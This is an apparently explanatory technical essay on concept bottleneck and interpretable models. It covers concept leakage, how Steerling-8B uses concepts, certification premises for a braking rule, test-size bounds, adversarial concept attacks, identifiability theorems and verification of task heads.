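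Because the scores depend linearly on h̄, each concept's contribution to each score can be calculated exactly. If "legal" has a strength of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector and the weights for "court" is 2.5, it adds 2.0 to the score for "court". Setting the strength to zero removes that amount. In examples from Ismail and colleagues, such changes removed unwanted topics from the text. The calculation shows that the model uses the strength, but not that the strength represents only "legal".

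The training labels leave room for other meanings. They apply to whole chunks of text, and the model combines its token values into a probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk:

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_t)

With 20 tokens and a value of 0.05 for each, P is already 0.64. The labels therefore constrain individual token values only loosely.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the model detects known concepts in unfamiliar text with an AUC of 96.2 per cent. It also reports that the concept module contributes over 84 per cent of token scores, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The 84 per cent includes discovered concepts, so it is not the share from named concepts alone.

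A high share for the named concepts would still not rule out leakage. The 33,000 named values are real numbers computed from a hidden state, h, which has only a few thousand values in a typical model of this size. In principle, the named values are enough to reconstruct the whole state, for the same reason that a long list of random concepts can preserve an image classifier's accuracy. Extra information doesn't even need to pass through the named values, because the unnamed part can carry it. In the design that Ismail and colleagues describe, training pushes the unnamed part towards h minus the contribution of the true named concepts. If this succeeds and the named values are correct, the two parts add up to the original h, so the layer separates the information into named and unnamed parts without reducing it.

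The concept layer can also miss information that the model carries forward from earlier words. The layer comes after the transformer, the main body of the network, where attention passes information between positions in the text. Something the model works out at the fifth word can influence the fiftieth without appearing in any concept value at the fifth. At the fiftieth word, that information has to pass through the concept layer, but it can do so as a discovered concept, as part of the residual or as extra information in a named concept's value.

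Ismail and colleagues ran two tests of how well the pathways are separated. They measured statistical dependence between the concept module and the residual, and found that it fell as the models grew. They also compared how well probes detect concepts in the two, and the probes still did better on the concept module. These tests are useful for detecting a side channel that duplicates named concepts, but they don't measure whether the value for "legal" also encodes something else.

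A LessWrong post about *Steerling-8B* raises a related worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even though the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This worry is overstated because the model computes its scores from the concept values, but it is still unclear what those values mean.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the concept module makes up only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the model also uses many unnamed concepts and a residual, so this is weak evidence that named concepts alone could support a capable language model.

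*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses ordinary language as the bottleneck instead. A frozen model that accepts images and text writes several captions for an image, and a separate classifier predicts the label from the captions. Training the classifier cannot change how the captions are written, so it cannot push them towards encoding the label in a way people can't read. The classifier can still learn to rely on background details, such as a forest path behind a cuckoo, but a person can see those details in the captions.

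### Testing a memory for leakage

Of the five main systems, only Grupen's agents had a test for extra information inside the concept values.

| System | Unnamed path to the output | Main evidence | Leakage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloch's world model | Residual, embeddings and probably memory | Concept accuracy, speed of adaptation | None |
| Grupen's agents | None | Reward, interventions | True concepts substituted in Clean Up |
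| Delfosse and colleagues' Atari agents | None | Game scores, readable decision trees | None, but training cannot alter the object values |
| Andreoni and colleagues' world model | None | Concept F1, success of plans | None in the main text |
| Guide Labs' Steerling-8B | Discovered concepts and residual | Benchmarks, concept detection | Separation of pathways only |

Substituting true concepts at every step, as Grupen did, would miss anything that a model such as Balloch's keeps in an unnamed memory. A better test would swap the memories of two episodes whose true concept values have matched at every step so far. If the predictions change, the memory contains information that is missing from the concepts. In the van example, swapping the memories of a drive with a child and a drive without one would reverse both predictions, even though "van ahead" was true throughout both drives.

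## Can a concept link be certified, and does joint training help?

Tests can expose a faulty concept link, but a model that passes them may still have one. A certificate has to be a proof, or a bound with stated assumptions, that a property holds over a stated set of cases. In the driving example, the property is that the car decelerates whenever a pedestrian is ahead. An argument for such a property has up to five premises.

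- *Routing:* the command depends on the image only through the concept values.
- *Content:* each value carries its own concept and nothing else that matters to the command.
- *Match:* each value agrees with the true concept in the situations the certificate covers.
- *Head:* the task head obeys the specification for every allowed combination of concept values.
- *Vocabulary:* the concept list contains everything the specification mentions.

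| Premise | Post-hoc probe | Independent CBM | Sequential CBM | Joint CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Fails, because the command comes from the full activations | Holds by construction if there is no side channel | Holds by construction if there is no side channel | Holds by construction if there is no side channel |
| Content | Nothing limits what the activations carry | Soft values can carry extra information, but training does not teach the head to use it | Soft values can carry extra information, and the head can learn to use it | Training rewards the encoder for adding information |
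| Match | Needs tests | Needs tests | Needs tests | Needs tests |
| Head | The rule must hold across the activation space | The rule must hold across the concept values | The rule must hold across the concept values | The rule must hold across the concept values |
| Vocabulary | Engineers can add a probe at any time | A new concept needs a new encoder output and a new head | A new concept needs a new encoder output and a new head | A new concept means retraining the whole model |

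The braking rule needs only four of these premises. When a pedestrian is ahead, the match premise guarantees that the value for "pedestrian ahead" is 1. The head premise means the command is then "decelerate", whatever the other values are, and routing guarantees that nothing else affects the command. The car therefore brakes even if the other values also encode a wet road. The content premise matters for specifications that forbid a dependence, such as a rule that a loan decision must ignore the applicant's postcode, and for anyone who wants to read or correct the values.

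### Routing and content

Whatever the training scheme, an engineer can confirm routing by checking in the architecture that every path from image to command passes through the concept values. A model with concept embeddings, residual units or memory outside the concept layer fails this check. Adding a probe does not confirm routing, because the network computes its command from the activations and would give the same command without the probe.

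Routing is also a weak property on its own. The random concept layers of Schmalwasser and colleagues have it, although their concepts mean nothing.

For a network without a bottleneck, the nearest substitute is to erase concepts and observe the prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction. For one group of ship photographs, "harbour" was enough: the network still predicted "ship" after every other concept on the list was erased. A full check has to try every combination of the concepts outside the set. With 18 concepts and one in the set, that is 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations per image. One run is enough if restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. Canizales and colleagues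 support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it. Erasing the listed concepts also leaves everything unlisted in the activations, so the method cannot show that the prediction depends only on named concepts.

The content premise is partly provable for hard values. Suppose a rounded value Ĉ is wrong in at most a share ε of cases, with ε below one half. Its information about anything beyond the true concept C cannot exceed the entropy of its errors:

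H(Ĉ | C) ≤ −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

For an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is 0.011 bits per concept, so ten such concepts can leak at most 0.11 bits together. The limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the error rate and the number of concepts rise. At the 3.4 per cent error rate of Koh and colleagues' sequential bird model, 112 hard concepts could leak up to 24 bits.

Soft values have no such limit, and joint training is the most likely to make the content premise fail because it rewards the encoder for using the spare capacity.

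### How much testing can establish

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that formal methods need a precise mathematical statement of correctness. Nobody has one for "a pedestrian is ahead", so no training scheme can prove that a value matches the true concept. Engineers have to use examples to estimate how well the two match.

Suppose they draw n images at random from the conditions of use, compare the concept value with a correct human label each time, and find no errors. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

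ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 images, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A single error among them would raise it to 0.16 per cent.

Even a low error rate of 0.1 per cent per image adds up over a long drive. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To get that chance below 1 per cent, the engineers would need an error rate of about 0.001 per cent, and showing this would take about 300,000 tests without an error. Successive video frames are not independent, so the calculation is less reliable for video. If nothing is known about how errors cluster, the only general upper bound on the chance of an error is 1,000 × 0.1 per cent, or 100 per cent, which is uninformative.

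The braking rule depends on missed pedestrians, so the test images must include pedestrians. If 1 per cent of images show one, 3,000 random images include about 30. Even if all 30 are detected, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 9.5 per cent. A bound of 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 images with pedestrians, or about 300,000 random ones. Longer concept lists also need more test images. Bounding the error rate for each of the 112 bird attributes at 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence that every bound holds, takes about 7,700 error-free images under the standard correction, up from 3,000 for one attribute.

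These bounds apply only to the distribution the test images came from. Suppose an encoder misses every pedestrian in a dark coat at night, and such scenes make up 0.05 per cent of the test distribution. The encoder has a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. On a rural route where these scenes make up 5 per cent of images, its error rate would be fifty times the certified bound. An encoder with poor grounding is especially vulnerable to such a change in distribution, since the clue it relies on may be absent on the new route.

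The same arithmetic applies to probes and to all three kinds of CBM, but they differ in how likely they are to pass. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the probes made the most concept errors.

### Attacks on concepts

Random tests give no bound for images an attacker chooses. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) searched for barely visible pixel changes that alter a CBM's concepts but leave its final prediction the same. On a knee X-ray, such a change can make the model report a large bone spur that does not exist while the arthritis grade stays correct, so someone who monitors only the grade would not notice the error.

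They tried three attacks: erasing concepts, introducing new ones, and doing both at once. The next table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the first attack erased. On X-rays, where concepts have graded values, a concept counted as erased if its value moved by more than 2.

| Model | Handwritten digits (%) | Birds (%) | Knee X-rays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
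| Joint, with defence | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

The defence is adversarial training. Each step finds the small change to the image that most damages the concept predictions, then trains the model to predict the right concepts for the altered image too. For the hybrid model, the first half of training updates only the encoder, and the second half updates both parts together.

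Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because it ties them to the prediction through accidental correlations. The erasure results fit that explanation, but the results of an attack on knee X-rays that tried to disturb all concepts at once do not. That attack moved the sequential model's concept values by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by only 0.57. It moved the defended models' values by less than 0.01. The defended models were much more robust to the attacks in the study, but a stronger search might still succeed, so these results do not certify the concept link.

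Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether a bottleneck helps. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rasheed and colleagues found CBMs, especially sequential ones, more accurate than ordinary networks under weak and moderate attacks. Rasheed and colleagues measured the final prediction, while Sinha and colleagues measured the concepts, so the findings can both be true.

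Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates, using a method called randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. If that class appears with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change to the input smaller than R can alter the result:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.13. In practice the probabilities are estimated from samples. The researchers in this study used 1,000 samples per image and bounded the probabilities with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the 3/n rule above for a clean test.

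They applied the noise to the list of numbers from which an image generator draws a picture. In a second version, they flipped the generator's concepts at random, for example by removing a bird's red wings, and certified how many flips would leave the predicted class unchanged. On birds, an ordinary network generally had larger certified radii than a post-hoc CBM under the first kind of noise, and the CBM had no consistent advantage under the second. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, both models were almost perfectly stable, and increasing the number of concepts did not make either one consistently more stable than the other. With 27 concepts, at the largest number of flips, the CBM changed its answer slightly less often than the ordinary network (9.29 against 9.42 per cent), but with 36 it did so slightly more often (3.11 against 2.65 per cent).

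These certificates bound how stable the predicted class is, but they don't show that the concept link is correct. A CBM that always classifies stripes as pedestrians can be perfectly stable. For a safety rule, stability can even be a fault, because if flipping "pedestrian ahead" in the picture leaves the command unchanged, the car is failing to respond to the pedestrian. The study also covers only generated images and post-hoc CBMs with frozen networks, so it doesn't show how jointly trained models would compare.

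### Theorems about learned concepts

Identifiability theorems state conditions under which the training data leave only one possible meaning for each concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves such a theorem, with five conditions, for CBMs that learn both the concepts and the task head.

- Each input determines its true concepts.
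- The true concepts determine the label.
- The head is "peaked". Suppose two combinations of concepts lead to different answers. Spreading probability over both must never make the head more confident than the better of the two does alone.
- The task has no shortcuts in which fixed but wrong concepts, a wrong head, or both give the right labels.
- The model fits the data distribution perfectly.

Every such model then has the intended concepts, though their order may differ and their values may be reversibly renamed. Its head undoes any renaming. The first condition already excludes the child behind the van, who is not visible in the current image.

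The fourth condition is hard to satisfy when the head is also learned, because a wrong head can compensate for wrong concepts, which allows more reasoning shortcuts. When the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd or even, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed, correct head and about 100,000 with a learned one.

They also tested whether supervision helps with this. The training set contained pairs of digits that were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can get all of these right by coding each odd digit as 1 and each even digit as 0, then subtracting the second code from the first, which gives 0, 0 and 1. The same rule gives −1 for a kind of pair not in the training set, even followed by odd. The table shows the F1 score of a CBM's final answers.

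| Supervision besides the task labels | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Head also trained on true concepts | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels for every image | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Full concept labels were therefore not enough for a jointly trained model, because they fix the encoder's output but not how the head uses it. Training the head on true concepts, as independent training does, closed most of the gap. Even then, the head scored only 0.69 on the new pairs when given the true digits, and that score varied widely between runs. Marconato and colleagues likewise conclude that concept labels and additional tasks reduce these joint shortcuts but cannot remove all of them.

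*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) starts from a network that has already separated the hidden causes of its images, such as an object's position and colour, into one variable each. The variables have no names, so the remaining task is to match them to concepts and convert their scales. The paper's first method fits each concept as a weighted combination of all the variables, with a penalty that pushes the weights of irrelevant variables towards zero, and picks the variable with the largest weight.

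For this method they prove how many labelled examples are enough. If each variable enters the fit through a single feature, the number is

n ≥ 64 c² σ² (1 + √(8L) + 8L) / E², where L = ln(d/δ)

d is the number of variables, δ is the accepted chance of failure, σ is the noise in the labels, E is the error allowed in the weights, and c is a constant that grows with the correlation the theorem permits. For ten variables, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.1, E = 0.5 and correlations of at most 1/28, n is about 2,500. A second, more flexible method has a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data.

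The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. The network must have separated the true causes perfectly, the human concepts must correspond to those causes, and the correlation between any two variables must stay below 1/14, or about 0.07. In the earlier example of pedestrians and zebra crossings, the correlation was 0.9. The method did tolerate higher correlations in experiments. On rendered images of three-dimensional objects, it matched every variable to the right concept from 100 labels with one of the networks. However, the matched variables predicted their concepts with an average R² of only 0.43, so a correctly matched variable can still follow its concept rather loosely.

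### Checking the task head

The task head is the part for which a proof is most realistic. Suppose the driving head computes a score from four hard concepts and decelerates if the score is positive:

score = −1 + 4 × pedestrian + 2 × red light − 1.5 × green light − 1 × car close behind

Four concepts have 16 combinations, and eight of them include a pedestrian. A program can try all eight. The lowest score, −1 + 4 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, occurs with a green light, no red light and a car close behind. The head therefore brakes whenever the encoder marks a pedestrian as present.

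Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations and 20 have about a million, so every combination can be checked. The 112 bird attributes have about 5 × 10³³, which is too many to check one by one. A linear head with 112 concepts is still easy to check, because the worst case sets each free concept to 1 if its weight is negative and to 0 otherwise. For a head with several layers, engineers can give a solver the head's arithmetic and the negation of the rule. If the solver proves that no input satisfies both, the rule holds. Large networks are hard for solvers, but a task head is usually far smaller than the image encoder in front of it.

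Proving the rule for every combination also ensures that errors in the other concepts cannot break it. If the engineers exclude combinations they consider impossible, such as a red and a green light in the same signal, the rule becomes easier to prove, but the proof then depends on the encoder never reporting both. With a side channel, the check must also cover the unnamed units. In the example, the proof holds only if those units can never lower the score by 0.5 or more.

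With soft values, the engineers have to decide which values count as "pedestrian ahead". If they include everything from 0.5 upwards, the lowest score is −1 + 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the rule fails. It holds only for values above 0.875. In the earlier example, the encoder outputs 0.9 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.8 for one on a wet road. With a green light and a car close behind, this car brakes on the dry road and accelerates on the wet one, although both values round to "yes".

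The problem grows when logical rules combine many probabilities. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study a car that must brake for a red light or a car in front, and must either brake or accelerate but not both. An object detector supplies the first two probabilities, and a second network supplies the probabilities of braking and accelerating. The probability that the outputs satisfy both rules is

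(1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

Suppose a slight change to the image can move "red light" between 0.3 and 0.4, "car in front" between 0.1 and 0.2, and "brake" between 0.6 and 0.9. The formula is linear in each quantity separately, so its extremes lie at corners, where every quantity is at one end of its range. With n quantities, there may be 2ⁿ corners to check. Evaluating even one can be hard because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the situations that satisfy the rules. Manginas and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard, so under standard assumptions no method can solve it quickly in general.

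They therefore compute looser but still safe limits by passing the whole ranges through the calculation. In the example, this lets "accelerate" vary between 0.1 and 0.4 independently of "brake", so the lower limit is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.65. The true minimum is 0.79, because a car that brakes with probability 0.6 accelerates with probability 0.4. The looser limit is still enough to verify this image, because 0.65 is above 0.5.

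The method took about 0.09 seconds per image on real dashcam footage, with two six-layer networks. It verified 96.8 per cent of test images when each pixel could change by 0.00001, 82.6 per cent at 0.0001, 6.2 per cent at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step scale. Because the limits are loose, the system might still obey the rule on an image that the method fails to verify. Successful verification is also limited, because "red light" in these rules means only the detector's output.

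### Concepts as the vocabulary of a proof

Engineers can also try to verify an existing classifier in terms of concepts, without training a bottleneck. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues devised a specification language for this in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024). A typical rule is that whenever the network predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than "ears".

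The method gives "wheels" a numerical meaning in three steps.

1. CLIP turns captions such as "a photo containing wheels" into vectors, and their average becomes the concept's direction.
2. A linear map converts the classifier's activations into CLIP's space.
3. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the converted activations and the concept's direction.

The proof doesn't need to analyze the encoder, because the concept strengths and the predicted class depend only on the activations it produces. Comparing two cosines for the same image cancels the length of the activation vector, which leaves a linear inequality. With a linear head, the whole check becomes a linear program, and a solver took only seconds per rule on ResNet18, a standard image network.

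This proof depends on the concept directions and the linear map, both of which Mangal and colleagues validated statistically. They measured how often the expected comparisons held on test photographs. For trucks, most held nearly always, but those involving the concept "text" did not. The map explained about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's image vectors, so the match premise depends on measurement here too.

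The proof must also specify which activation vectors it covers. Most possible vectors correspond to no real image, so rule violations among them are uninteresting. Describing exactly which vectors real images produce is an unsolved problem, according to Mangal and colleagues, who instead drew boxes around the activations of known photographs. A new photograph of a truck can produce activations outside its box, where the proof does not apply. Large boxes contained many violations, and smaller boxes contained fewer. Three boxes satisfied every rule, but each contained only a single point.

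Several of the same researchers then turned from proofs to monitoring. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) compare all pairs of 18 concepts for each new image and check whether the pattern looks more like those of correct or incorrect predictions. This method detected misclassified and adversarial images with about 80 per cent accuracy. Using CLIP's representation of the image as the reference, they traced about 90 per cent of the adversarial failures to the encoder and 10 per cent to the head. If that is right, a proof about the head alone does not cover most adversarial failures. A monitor like this can catch some failures of a concept link during use, but it is wrong about one time in five, so it cannot replace the missing premise.

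Adding a concept is easier with this approach than with a CBM. An engineer who needs "cyclist" can write new captions instead of collecting labels and retraining. But captions can produce a direction for any phrase, even if the network does not represent the concept, and Mangal and colleagues would not attempt verification for concepts that CLIP represents poorly. The verification tools also have limits. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the standard file formats cannot express every specification users want, including rules that relate several networks. A rule that connects a pedestrian detector to a separate driving network is one example. Manginas and colleagues avoided this restriction by merging their two networks and the logical rules into one large network before verification.

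### Joint or independent training

The bottleneck makes the model use its concepts to solve the task, and engineers can confirm this with interventions. This is the best argument for joint training, but it applies equally to independent training, which has the same bottleneck. Joint training itself adds two things. The task can help determine what a concept means, as the third sum did in the digit example, and the two parts of the model fit each other better, which made Koh and colleagues' bird model more accurate. Higher accuracy can support a certificate indirectly, because developers who are satisfied with a bottleneck have less reason to add a side channel.

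The case for independent training is that each half can have its own certificate. For the encoder, engineers bound the rate at which it misses pedestrians. For the head, they prove that it decelerates for every combination of values that includes a pedestrian. If the encoder's values are hard and nothing bypasses them, the results combine:

P(car fails to decelerate | pedestrian ahead) ≤ P(encoder misses the pedestrian | pedestrian ahead)

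If the encoder misses no pedestrians in 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrian images, the right-hand side is at most 0.1 per cent per image for that distribution, with 95 per cent confidence. When the company moves to a new city, it has to repeat the encoder tests but not the proof. It can also switch to a better encoder and keep the head, because the head learned from the same true concept values that the specification refers to and does not rely on how a particular encoder represents them.

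A jointly trained model with soft values loses much of this convenience. Its head may compensate for a concept value that is systematically too low, so replacing the encoder with one that estimates the concept correctly can make the predictions worse.

Joint training does not rule out a certificate, however, because the proof and the tests apply to the finished model. Engineers can round a joint model's concept values, measure the encoder's errors and verify the head as they would for an independent model. If accuracy holds up after rounding, they have the same guarantee. If accuracy falls sharply, the model was relying on something other than its yes-or-no concepts, and they can retrain the head on true values or accept a less accurate model. Joint training may produce a better candidate for certification, but it satisfies no premise that independent training leaves unmet, and it makes the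 content premise harder to satisfy.
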